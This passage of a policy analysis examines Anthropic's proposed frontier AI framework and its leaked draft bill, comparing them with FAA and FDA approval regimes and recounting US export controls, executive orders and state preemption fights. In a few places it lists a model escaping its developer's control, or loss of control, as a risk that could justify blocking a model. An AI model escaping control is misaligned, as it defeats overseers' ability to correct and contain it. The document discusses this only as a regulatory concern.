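This restriction fits awkwardly with the emergency exception. If a catastrophe were imminent, the Agency might impose temporary restrictions that would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. But someone must first decide that the danger is imminent, and under cabined discretion, the Agency may not rely on its own view. The two rules are compatible if an evaluator must first find a significant risk and the Agency then judges only how urgent it is, though Anthropic does not say this explicitly.

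Mowshowitz doubts that the word "imminent" would restrain anyone. He notes that in June the government forced Fable 5 offline with 90 minutes' notice, though he saw no imminent danger. An equal-treatment rule might have helped Anthropic, since Sexton observes that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently despite its similar capabilities. But someone would still have to decide which models are "equivalent".

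The framework could produce very different laws, depending on which options lawmakers choose. In the weakest version, the Agency could only sue for fines, and a rich company might pay them and keep selling its model. In the strongest, the Agency could order a model off the market on its own judgement, and the company would have to go to court to resume selling it. Only a version close to the strongest would give the government the power Amodei describes in the essay.

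### One model and two evaluators

A hypothetical example shows who could stop a model and when. Suppose lawmakers adopt all of Anthropic's proposed remedies and safeguards, and a covered company releases a new model on 1 February. Its system card rates the biological risk as low, but a patient user can get past the model's safeguards and get real help making a dangerous virus. The next risk report, published on 1 July, repeats the mistake. The evaluator takes nine weeks to review it, as METR did with Anthropic's February report.

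| Date | If the evaluator finds the danger | If the evaluator misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February: release | Only the company can stop the release | Only the company can stop the release |
| 2 September: review of the July report | The Agency can sue, and can restrict the model at once if the danger is imminent | The Agency has no grounds to act |
| Autumn | A court can limit the model's use and ban the company's further releases | The model stays on sale, even if the Agency's own scientists discover the flaw |
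| Early March: review of the January report | The company can release new models if it has fixed the problem | The Agency gets its next chance to act |

Even the good evaluator's finding comes seven months after release. The Agency can then act but does not have to, and the company can argue in court that the risk is not "significant". If the evaluator misses the danger, the model could be on sale for 13 months before another review gives the Agency grounds to act.

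Suppose, in the version with the careless evaluator, an intelligence service tells the Agency about the flaw on 10 September. Officials could warn the company and the evaluator and hope that one of them changed its mind. They might also be tempted to claim that the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time, which would use a rule about the quality of evaluations to get around the limits on their discretion. Or they could use another law, as the government did in June when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

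An actual attack would not give the Agency grounds to act either. The company would have to report it as a critical safety incident, but such incidents are not on the list of violations. The Agency would still need the company or an evaluator to conclude that the model posed a significant risk. The company would probably withdraw the model after a disaster anyway, but the omission is strange, and lawmakers could correct it by adding critical safety incidents to the list.

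The example also contradicts some early accounts of the proposal. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted auditors to have "effective veto power". Under the framework, an evaluator who finds a danger can only publish the finding, and any further action is up to the Agency. A finding of no danger has more influence on the outcome, because under cabined discretion it prevents the Agency from acting. The framework doesn't require a company to have a licence to release a model, although Mowshowitz describes the essay's plan as a licensing regime.

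### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer does need permission, which the FAA gives by issuing a type certificate for the design. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a seven-phase process that begins when the manufacturer presents its design and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the exact rules the aircraft must meet, and the two sides agree on the tests, analyses and inspections that will show whether it meets them. The manufacturer builds prototypes and tests them on the ground and in the air while FAA staff check the results. The FAA issues the type certificate only after these steps, and the manufacturer needs another certificate for mass production.

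The federal rule on applications puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, which must show that its aircraft meets the requirements, including any special conditions the FAA sets. The U.S. Code requires the FAA to issue the certificate once it finds that the design meets its minimum standards, and lets it demand any test it considers necessary for safety. The FAA can later amend or revoke the certificate, and it can ground a whole fleet in an emergency.

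Aircraft manufacturers can appeal a technical decision to more senior FAA officials, but the statute bars courts from reviewing the outcome. Anthropic would give AI developers a faster route to a judge than aircraft manufacturers have in such disputes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The law allows the FAA to delegate some of this checking, and the manufacturer's own employees do much of the work on a new airliner. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how badly delegation can fail. Boeing had added software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots, and each activation relied on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2017.

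Faulty sensor readings then triggered the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, later than regulators in China and Europe, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

In 2020, Congress tightened the rules by requiring the maker of a large airliner to tell the FAA about any system that can control the aircraft without a command from the crew, even where the FAA has delegated the checks. The maker must also disclose later changes to the design. A company that knowingly breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The revenue-linked penalties that Anthropic proposes for AI developers could be much heavier.

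AI evaluators would work for outside organisations, so the framework avoids the worst feature of Boeing's arrangement, in which the company's employees checked their own employer. But when those checks failed, the FAA could still ground the aircraft on its own judgement, whereas the Agency's limited discretion would not give it that power.

The case also shows that a regulator needs expertise as well as broad powers. The FAA had full authority to refuse the certificate in 2017, but it did not know what the software could do. An Agency with strong powers and few experts could easily make the same mistake.

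### How drugs reach and leave the market

The rule for drugs is similar. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approval in effect, and the manufacturer must supply evidence that the drug is safe and works. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether that evidence is good enough, and the drug stays off the market if a trial is inconclusive.

The government can later withdraw a drug's approval. The grounds in the drug statute, as reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), include new information showing no substantial evidence that the drug works, and an untrue statement of a material fact in the application. The FDA must normally notify the company and offer a hearing first. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend the approval immediately after finding an "imminent hazard to the public health".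 The company then gets an expedited hearing, under the regulation in eCFR's *Withdrawal of approval of an application or abbreviated application*.

The Secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood. The court in *Forsham v. Califano* noted that the drug also allowed diabetics who could not keep to a strict diet to control their condition and put off taking insulin, but it let the suspension stand. The Secretary, who holds the emergency power, is a politician, but the law requires a specific finding and gives the company a hearing soon afterwards.

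| | Aircraft | Drugs | Anthropic's framework, with all its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before release | Type certificate | FDA approval | No approval |
| Burden of proof | On the manufacturer | On the manufacturer | On the Agency, which must prove a violation |
| If tests are inconclusive | Stays off the market | Stays off the market | Stays on the market |
| Can the regulator rely on its own view of the risk? | Yes | Yes | No |
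| In an emergency | The FAA grounds the aircraft | The Secretary suspends approval and a hearing follows | Temporary limits end unless a court upholds them |

Anthropic's design is weaker than both of Amodei's models in every row. The treatment of inconclusive tests may matter most, because evaluators can rarely reach firm conclusions about loss of control or automated research.

### Where AI differs

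Some of this weakness is justified, because the FAA and FDA test products against standards that took decades to develop, and AI has nothing comparable. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that testers can learn a lot about a model but cannot say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. If Congress required developers to prove that their models were safe, the Agency would have to either refuse nearly every model or accept whatever evidence companies usually offered.

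The FAA's special conditions are a partial answer, because they cover aircraft features that its ordinary rules don't address. But most of a novel aircraft is familiar, so the FAA has to write new rules only for the unusual parts. For a frontier model, the Agency would have to write most of the rules from scratch.

Approval on the FDA's timetable would also be far too slow for AI models, which companies replace every few months. Amodei complains later in the essay that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the system. Sexton, who supports mandatory vetting, cites a sunscreen ingredient that the FDA approved in June 2026, years after people in Europe and Asia had started using it.

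An AI model can be much easier or much harder to withdraw than a drug. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off for everyone within hours, while a drug maker must recover packets from pharmacies and homes. But no one can recall weights that have been stolen or downloaded, or an exploit or virus design that a user has already obtained. For the most dangerous abilities, a check before release is therefore far more useful than the power to withdraw the model later.

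### Narrow or broad powers

The risk of political abuse is the main reason for keeping the Agency's powers narrow. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) warns that an agency with the power to approve models would invite regulatory capture and punish companies the government disliked. He accuses the FDA of imposing extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and thinks the temptation would be greater with AI because models produce speech.

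Mistakes and delays also cause harm. Wrongly banning a model that finds software flaws would leave cyber defenders with worse tools. Models also improve so quickly that a blocked model could be obsolete by the time the company won its case in court.

Londoño nevertheless considers the informal system the White House built in 2026 worse than an FDA for AI. An ordinary regulator must give its reasons in public, hear appeals and stay within the limits Congress sets. In August, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Officials will still have this informal power to block models if Congress refuses to create a formal one.

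Limiting the Agency's discretion under the new law would not fix this by itself, because nothing in the framework would limit export controls or the government's other existing powers. Unless Congress narrowed those as well, an administration could still use them to stop a model that it could not block under the new law.

Sexton argues for broader powers. He wants the question "Is this model safe to release?" answered for every frontier model before launch, with help from intelligence agencies using classified information. This would help in the example of the careless evaluator, where the Agency learned of the flaw from an intelligence service but could not act. He would also make decisions temporary and as reversible as possible, and give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. Wrong decisions would then do less damage, which weakens the case for narrow powers.

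A rough calculation shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose that an evaluator and the Agency's scientists each overlook 20% of dangerous models and wrongly condemn 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are independent. With cabined discretion, the government stops a model only if the evaluator finds a danger and the Agency agrees. If either one could trigger a block, the results would be very different:

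| | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Both must find a danger | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% |
| Either can find a danger | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96% | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% |

The error rates are invented, and the real difference would be smaller because both groups would probably use similar tests and make some of the same mistakes. But missing a third of dangerous models is hard to accept if one of them could help start a pandemic, and blocking nearly a fifth of safe models would be a heavy burden on the industry.

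Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by letting the Agency order a second independent evaluation when its scientists disagree with an evaluator, and restrict the model for a few weeks while it takes place, subject to a judge's approval. The framework does not include this power. Officials still could not ban a model on their own opinion, but a single careless evaluator could no longer prevent them from acting. Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in the bill it later circulated, which set a narrower test for blocking a model.

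## State laws and Anthropic's draft bill

A federal law on frontier AI would have to settle what happens to existing state laws. Federal law prevails when the two conflict, and Congress can also list subjects on which states may no longer make rules. Courts sometimes infer such a bar when Congress has regulated a subject so thoroughly that it seems to have left no room for the states, which lawyers call "occupying the field".

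Congress can make its rules either a floor or a ceiling. Suppose federal law requires an outside review every six months and California requires one every three. California can keep its stricter rule if the federal one is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

### Anthropic's position in June

In the Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic argues that Congress should override state law only by enacting a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework", and that states should otherwise keep full authority to legislate.

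Even a strong federal law would override state rules only on matters Congress had expressly taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts could not infer a wider override and would have to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states.

A company that followed the federal rules would also not be protected from lawsuits under state law. Suppose an evaluator clears a model and a criminal then uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Patients' families could still sue the developer for negligence, and the developer could not end the case just by citing the evaluation. This would give companies a reason to fix dangers that evaluators miss, which matters because a careless evaluator could prevent the Agency from acting. But lawsuits come only after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

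The condition is ambiguous because Anthropic presents several options for the power to block models. Read literally, "the strongest measures" would include letting the Agency itself order a model off the market. On that reading, a law that only let the Agency sue would be too weak to justify overriding the states.

### Preemption as a bargaining chip

Preemption matters so much in Washington because it could be traded for strict federal rules. AI companies would rather follow one national rulebook than fifty state ones. Supporters of strict federal rules have struggled to find enough votes, and preemption is the main thing they can offer in return.

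Several such deals were under discussion in 2026. On 4 June, six days before Amodei's essay, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would cover state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The Next Web reported that Congress was also negotiating a deal to exchange preemption for online safety legislation. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators had a draft that would allow the government to block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

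The Senate draft offered roughly the trade that Anthropic had said it could accept. Quartz (2026) summarised the company's June position as leaving state rules intact unless Congress matched the rigour of Anthropic's proposals, so its support for a deal would depend on how strong the federal rules were.

Such a deal would benefit companies as soon as it became law, but it would benefit the public only if the federal regulator had enough money and used its powers. Without the threat of stricter state laws, companies would also have less reason to support a stronger federal law later. And the country would lose a way to try out rules. CSIS calls the states "laboratories of democracy", though it finds that their strictest bills have failed and that the ones that passed mostly copy what companies already do.

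Few people expected Anthropic to propose overriding state AI laws after it had spent much of the previous two years resisting preemption. In an early December post on X, reproduced in full in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), Amodei recalled that the company had fought several attempts at preemption in Congress. It had also funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against strict AI regulation. He added that the passage of California's SB 53 had let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

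### The draft that Politico published

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the framework's ideas into legislative language but did not include everything the company wanted in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his explanation at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

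Under the draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would fill the role that the framework gives to an unnamed Agency, and would have to ask a federal court for an order.

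Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and assess developers periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours, but Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period would begin only when the assessment was complete. An evaluator who found such a risk in the first week of a nine-week review would not have to report it for another eight weeks.

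The draft would override state requirements on public disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which make up most of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Illinois's yearly audits, due to begin in 2028, would probably never take place. State laws on child safety and civil rights would stay in force. Hashim adds that state legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

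| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | An unnamed Agency | The Commerce Department |
| Grounds for blocking | Missing reports, an unsuitable evaluator, too little time or access, or a finding of "significant" catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Risks that could lead to a block | Biological weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, automated research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
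| Who orders the block | The Agency or a court, as lawmakers choose | A federal court |
| Evaluators | Must certify their independence; government sets standards and explores licensing | Register and certify themselves; no standards or licensing |
| Payment of evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; pooled or government funding suggested | The developer may pay if the fee does not depend on the result |
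| Evaluator's deadline for urgent warnings | None | 72 hours after completing the assessment |
| Updating the rules | Yearly review by the Agency, possibly with power to write rules | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for safe models |
| State AI laws | Overridden only by a federal regime as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overridden on disclosure, incident reporting and evaluation |
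| State lawsuits | Compliance with federal rules gives no immunity | State common law on liability survives |

The draft differs most from the framework in its use of the word "imminent." The draft would require imminence before the government could block any model, while the framework requires it only when the Agency wants to restrict a model before a court has ruled. Under the draft, a company that refused an evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator might face other penalties, but neither failure would be grounds for taking its model off the market.

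In the earlier example, a model gives a patient user real help in making a dangerous virus. Even if an evaluator called the risk significant, the company's lawyers could argue under the draft that nothing is imminent, because nobody knows of a user who is making a virus. If the government had to identify such a user first, it might block the model too late.

The draft improves on the framework in places. It gives evaluators a deadline for urgent warnings and names a regulator. Hashim, although a critic, also considers its provisions on models that escape containment and on automated AI research useful. The bill does not make automated AI research a ground for blocking.

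Anthropic's draft bill does not meet the company's own condition for preempting state laws. It would override them in return for weaker regulation than Anthropic had said Congress must enact first. From the framework's enforcement options, the draft takes the court requirement, which is a safeguard against overreach, but omits several of the grounds for action.

### Would a dangerous model be harder to stop?

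Hashim argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, and that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The Commerce Department would have to make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would then decide every question "without deference" to either of them.

Judges often defer to an agency on technical matters because its scientists know more than judges do. Without deference, a judge with no training in virology would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. The company would usually know far more than the government about its own model, and it could afford excellent lawyers.

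The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. His objection is fair but slightly overstated, because the judge would already have heard about the danger when the government proved a risk of catastrophe, which it must do before the court can block anything. Still, federal judges ordinarily weigh the harm on both sides when deciding on an injunction, and mentioning only one side in the statute could lead a judge to give that side more weight.

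A rough calculation shows why low probabilities matter here. At the revenue it reported in May, Anthropic would lose about $1.8 billion in sales if a court stopped all its business for two weeks. Suppose that a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a pandemic that costs $10 trillion:

expected loss = 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The pandemic numbers are invented, but on these assumptions a two-week halt would be well worthwhile. Yet few judges would call a one-in-a-thousand risk "imminent". Mowshowitz makes the related objection that weighing harms against benefits works for ordinary hazards, but some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

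None of the three state laws on frontier AI allows the state to block a model, so the draft would mostly prevent states from creating that power. Calvin thinks it also "likely makes it harder than under existing law" to get a court order restricting frontier models.

The effect on federal powers is less certain. Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model. Tech Times UK describes the bar as applying to suspensions under the bill's own procedure, and Cimino says that export controls and other national security powers would remain. If he is right, the government could still do what it did to Fable 5 in June, and it would mainly be the states that lost power. If the bar is as broad as Stanciuc suggests, Congress would take away the only power the government has used to stop a frontier model.

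The answer also affects how to judge Anthropic's motives. Hashim sees the draft as an attempt at self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. That motive would be understandable after June. But if export controls remained available, the draft would not have protected Anthropic from the kind of order the Commerce Department had used against it.

### Weak evaluators and fixed rules

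Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expects that without standards or licences, evaluators will compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The draft's ban on fees that depend on the result would not prevent this, because a company could pay the same fee whatever the evaluator found and hire a more lenient one next time.

This is the "evaluator shopping" that Anthropic warned about in June, but the draft omits remedies that Anthropic suggested then, such as licensing and random assignment. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluator will probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator could therefore leave the Commerce Department without evidence for a court case.

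Congress would also have to pass another law to correct any of this, because the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argues that a federal regime that replaces state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. Hashim finds the rigidity indefensible given the forecasts of Anthropic itself, whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently suggested that full recursive self-improvement might arrive in 2027.

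A law with fixed thresholds and no power to update them has the weaknesses Amodei warned about in his June essay. Preventing states from filling the gaps would make those weaknesses harder to correct.

Hashim also cites criticism from Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The draft would have overridden much of that law before it took effect. By 20 October, Anthropic, long seen as the safety-minded AI company, was on the defensive, according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

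### Cimino's reply

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He called the language "not precise enough" and promised to bring it closer to the framework. He wanted to make clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He still favoured common federal standards for public disclosure and incident reporting.

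His explanation was partly political. Some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that does not also restrain regulation, so a bill without preemption may not get their votes. That explains why the draft included some preemption, but not why it included so much in return for such weak federal rules.

Cimino also defended preemption as a normal feature of American law, citing nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. These precedents differ on liability. The federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, but in 1984 the Supreme Court let the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, seek punitive damages under state law. In 2008 the Court ruled that federal approval of a high-risk medical device blocks most lawsuits under state law claiming the device is unsafe. Anthropic's June position resembles the nuclear rule, and Cimino says the draft would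 likewise preserve state common law on liability.

He made no firm promise about blocking models. He said that a power to halt them needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government can never use the power. He compared the procedure to how courts can act quickly on urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

Mowshowitz replies that workplace law is tougher than this comparison implies. When workers face imminent danger, the government can ask a court for a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The law's definition of imminent danger is also more useful to a regulator, because it covers any danger that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously harm someone before ordinary enforcement could remove it, and it does not require 50 victims. Congress could adapt this definition for AI. A model that helped users design viruses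 could then qualify even if nobody had found an active plot, as long as serious harm was likely before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

Mowshowitz would go further by letting officials take a model down first and defend the decision in court afterwards. He argues that the government already does this, as it did with Fable 5, but without proper rules. Anthropic's framework would allow something similar in emergencies.

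Cimino defended the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people by saying they come from California law, although he accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. California does use these numbers, but to define the risks that a company must plan for and disclose, and it requires only that such a risk be "foreseeable and material". The draft would use them to decide when the government may act, and would also require the danger to be imminent. A threshold can be far too high for that purpose even if it is reasonable for planning and disclosure.

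### Amodei's statement in December

Amodei addressed the draft in his December post, a reply to a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. According to 凤凰网's text, he took responsibility for two mistakes: the company had packaged the language to look like a complete bill, and the preemption provisions were too broad. He also wrote that he had not read the draft.

He said the October text had never been a major effort to pass a law. Some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative form, and he had told his team to go ahead to show that Anthropic was serious. He contrasted this with California's SB 1047 in 2024, when he spent hours a day for several weeks reading the bill, talking to other companies and drafting alternatives. If the October text had been a comparable effort, he wrote, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it in Washington.

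This makes it more believable that the draft departed from the framework by mistake, but it is less convincing as a defence of the process. Binding federal rules were the main request in Amodei's June essay, and members of Congress had no reason to think he cared little about an Anthropic text on that subject. Amodei says he did not intend the draft even as a starting point for negotiations, but other companies could still have used it to argue that the leading advocate of regulation was asking for nothing more.

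He also said that Anthropic's private lobbying had always exactly matched its public proposals, which is hard to reconcile with his admission about preemption. It would be more defensible to say that Anthropic had meant them to match.

Amodei maintained his position on the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that has to justify its decisions to a judge may be stricter in practice than one with unlimited power to block models, which may never develop a rigorous procedure and may end up approving too much. He acknowledged that Anthropic is not free of bias, but asked safety advocates not to dismiss the argument just because it also suits the company.

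The Boeing 737 MAX partly supports his view, since the FAA had ample authority and still certified a dangerous aircraft. But a court hearing checks only a decision to block. If the Commerce Department chose not to act on a warning, it would not have to justify itself to a judge, and fear of losing in court might make inaction more attractive. Congress could correct this by requiring the department to publish its reasons, with secrets removed, whenever it declined to act on an evaluator's warning.

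Amodei did not promise a new bill. He thought an informal framework might work better because members of Congress could use parts of it in their own bills. Anthropic would support a bill or propose amendments depending on how well the bill fit the principles in his latest essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published the week before.

He also wrote that federal rules should mainly be a floor. This goes further than the June framework, under which a strong enough federal law could stop states from setting their own rules on testing. According to Cimino, some members of Congress want preemption in return for their votes, and Amodei's position gives up most of what Anthropic could offer them. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, so those votes may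 matter less from then. But President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

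## What the US government and Congress did

While members of Congress negotiated, the executive branch was already influencing which models companies could sell. President Trump signed an order on AI security eight days before Amodei published his essay, and the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market two days after the essay came out.

### The executive order of 2 June

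Executive Order 14409 creates a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to powerful models. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to design it. The scheme has four parts:

1. The director of the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
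2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before a limited release to partners, not before a public launch. The order does not limit how long a model may then stay with the partners.

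The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, argues that the president could not have created such a requirement without either an existing statute, which the order does not rely on, or a new one from Congress. It expected courts to stop any attempt to do so without one. The disclaimer applies only to this order and does not stop officials from using powers they have under other laws.

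Amodei wrote that he was "grateful" for the order because it moved the government incrementally towards a greater role in AI, and that Anthropic's proposal went further. He did not list what the order lacks compared with what he asked for. It covers only one of his four risks, hacking, is voluntary for developers, and gives the government no new way to stop a release. Its threshold depends on classified tests, so outsiders cannot check which models qualify.

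Other parts of the order are closer to the second half of Anthropic's framework, which covers society's defences. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws, confirm them and coordinate repairs. Federal agencies were also to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI tools for cyber defence.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department applied export controls to both models. Accounts of the order differ. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. The technology writer Timothy B. Lee writes in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) that the administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Both accounts can be right,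 because an online service cannot easily check every customer's nationality, so a ban on foreign users probably left Anthropic little choice but to withdraw the models from everyone.

The Commerce Department's power over exports normally comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company exports sensitive technology. Under the department's rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States also counts as an export, so export controls are unusually powerful against a product with users worldwide. Congress exempted decisions under the act from the statute that companies ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies in court, but a company can still argue that a decision is unconstitutional.

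The administration acted "because of security fears", according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary published the day after the order, expresses doubt that the model seriously frightened officials and interprets the order as another move in the administration's dispute with Anthropic. The two had been feuding for almost a year, since the company tried to insist on safeguards for military uses of Claude, and the administration had claimed that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

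Anthropic took the models down and still held that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments. The Transformer commentary agrees but calls the June action the worst version of a licensing system, because officials imposed it after the release and without clear rules. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

### From one order to licensing in practice

Lee writes that the big question after 12 June was whether the administration had singled out Anthropic or was adopting a policy for the whole industry. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE, a risk intelligence company, reports in *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default",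 but that cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release.

The restriction on OpenAI weakens the theory that the June order was only about the feud with Anthropic. It doesn't rule out favouritism, because OpenAI could negotiate before its launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using.

OpenAI's limited release also followed the sequence in the executive order, with government access first, trusted partners next and the public last, but OpenAI did not regard it as a free choice. When Trump signed the order, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that it would create an involuntary system of advance approval, and the foundation considered the events of June proof. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, also concludes that the arrangement amounts to licensing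 in practice.

This description fits GPT-5.6, since OpenAI delayed a wide release until the government was satisfied. It fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic released that model without asking permission. But what happened to Fable 5 would give any developer a strong reason to ask first, whatever the order says about voluntary cooperation. Just Security's prediction about the courts assumed that the government would impose a formal permit and that a company would sue, but officials did not need a formal permit if companies preferred to comply.

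The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. In November, The Information reported that officials were still refusing to release information about it. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions. RANE warns that such limits could slow American companies and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

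### Amodei's safeguards and the June order

In the essay, Amodei asked for a blocking power limited to four risks, informed by a third-party assessment, and with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Export controls do not reliably meet any of these conditions. The government can use them for any purpose connected to national security or foreign policy, and the law does not require an outside assessment of the product. Officials can treat two similar companies differently, and a company that objects has much weaker access to the courts than it would under Anthropic's framework.

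The June order had one advantage over Anthropic's framework: speed. The government acted three days after the release, whereas the framework could leave a dangerous model on sale for months until an evaluator finished a review. If Fable 5 had really been helping people build weapons, the order would have limited the damage. But neither the public nor a judge had a good way to find out whether the model was doing that.

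### The White House accord

On 29 September the administration added voluntary commitments from AI companies, which signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems far beyond human ability, according to a November article by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

The first firm dates became public on 3 December, when Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, set that deadline. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

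This is much faster than the six months Anthropic's framework would allow, and it may be too fast. The companies will have to hire auditors a month before the standards for internal controls are due, and experienced evaluators are already scarce. In a hurry, a company could hire a general consulting firm that lacks expertise in biological weapons.

The accord also lacks the most important part of Amodei's proposal, which is legal power for the government to act on an auditor's findings. Officials could pressure a company that broke its promise, but only with the same informal power they used in June.

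### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the House draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft covered much more than frontier models. It included provisions on AI education, fraud, whistleblowers and the energy efficiency of data centres, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* briefing. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

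The frontier part of the draft relied on independent verification organisations, private bodies that would monitor the most powerful models and report to the government at least twice a year. The government, not the developer, would decide how much risk was acceptable. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could go to court, according to the Washington Examiner article.

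These ideas resemble Anthropic's, but the draft came out six days before the essay, so the essay cannot have inspired it. Hadfield and Clark had already proposed private verifiers under public supervision in 2019. Charlie Bullock of LawAI attributes the wider change in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, writing in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the debate had shifted remarkably since then.

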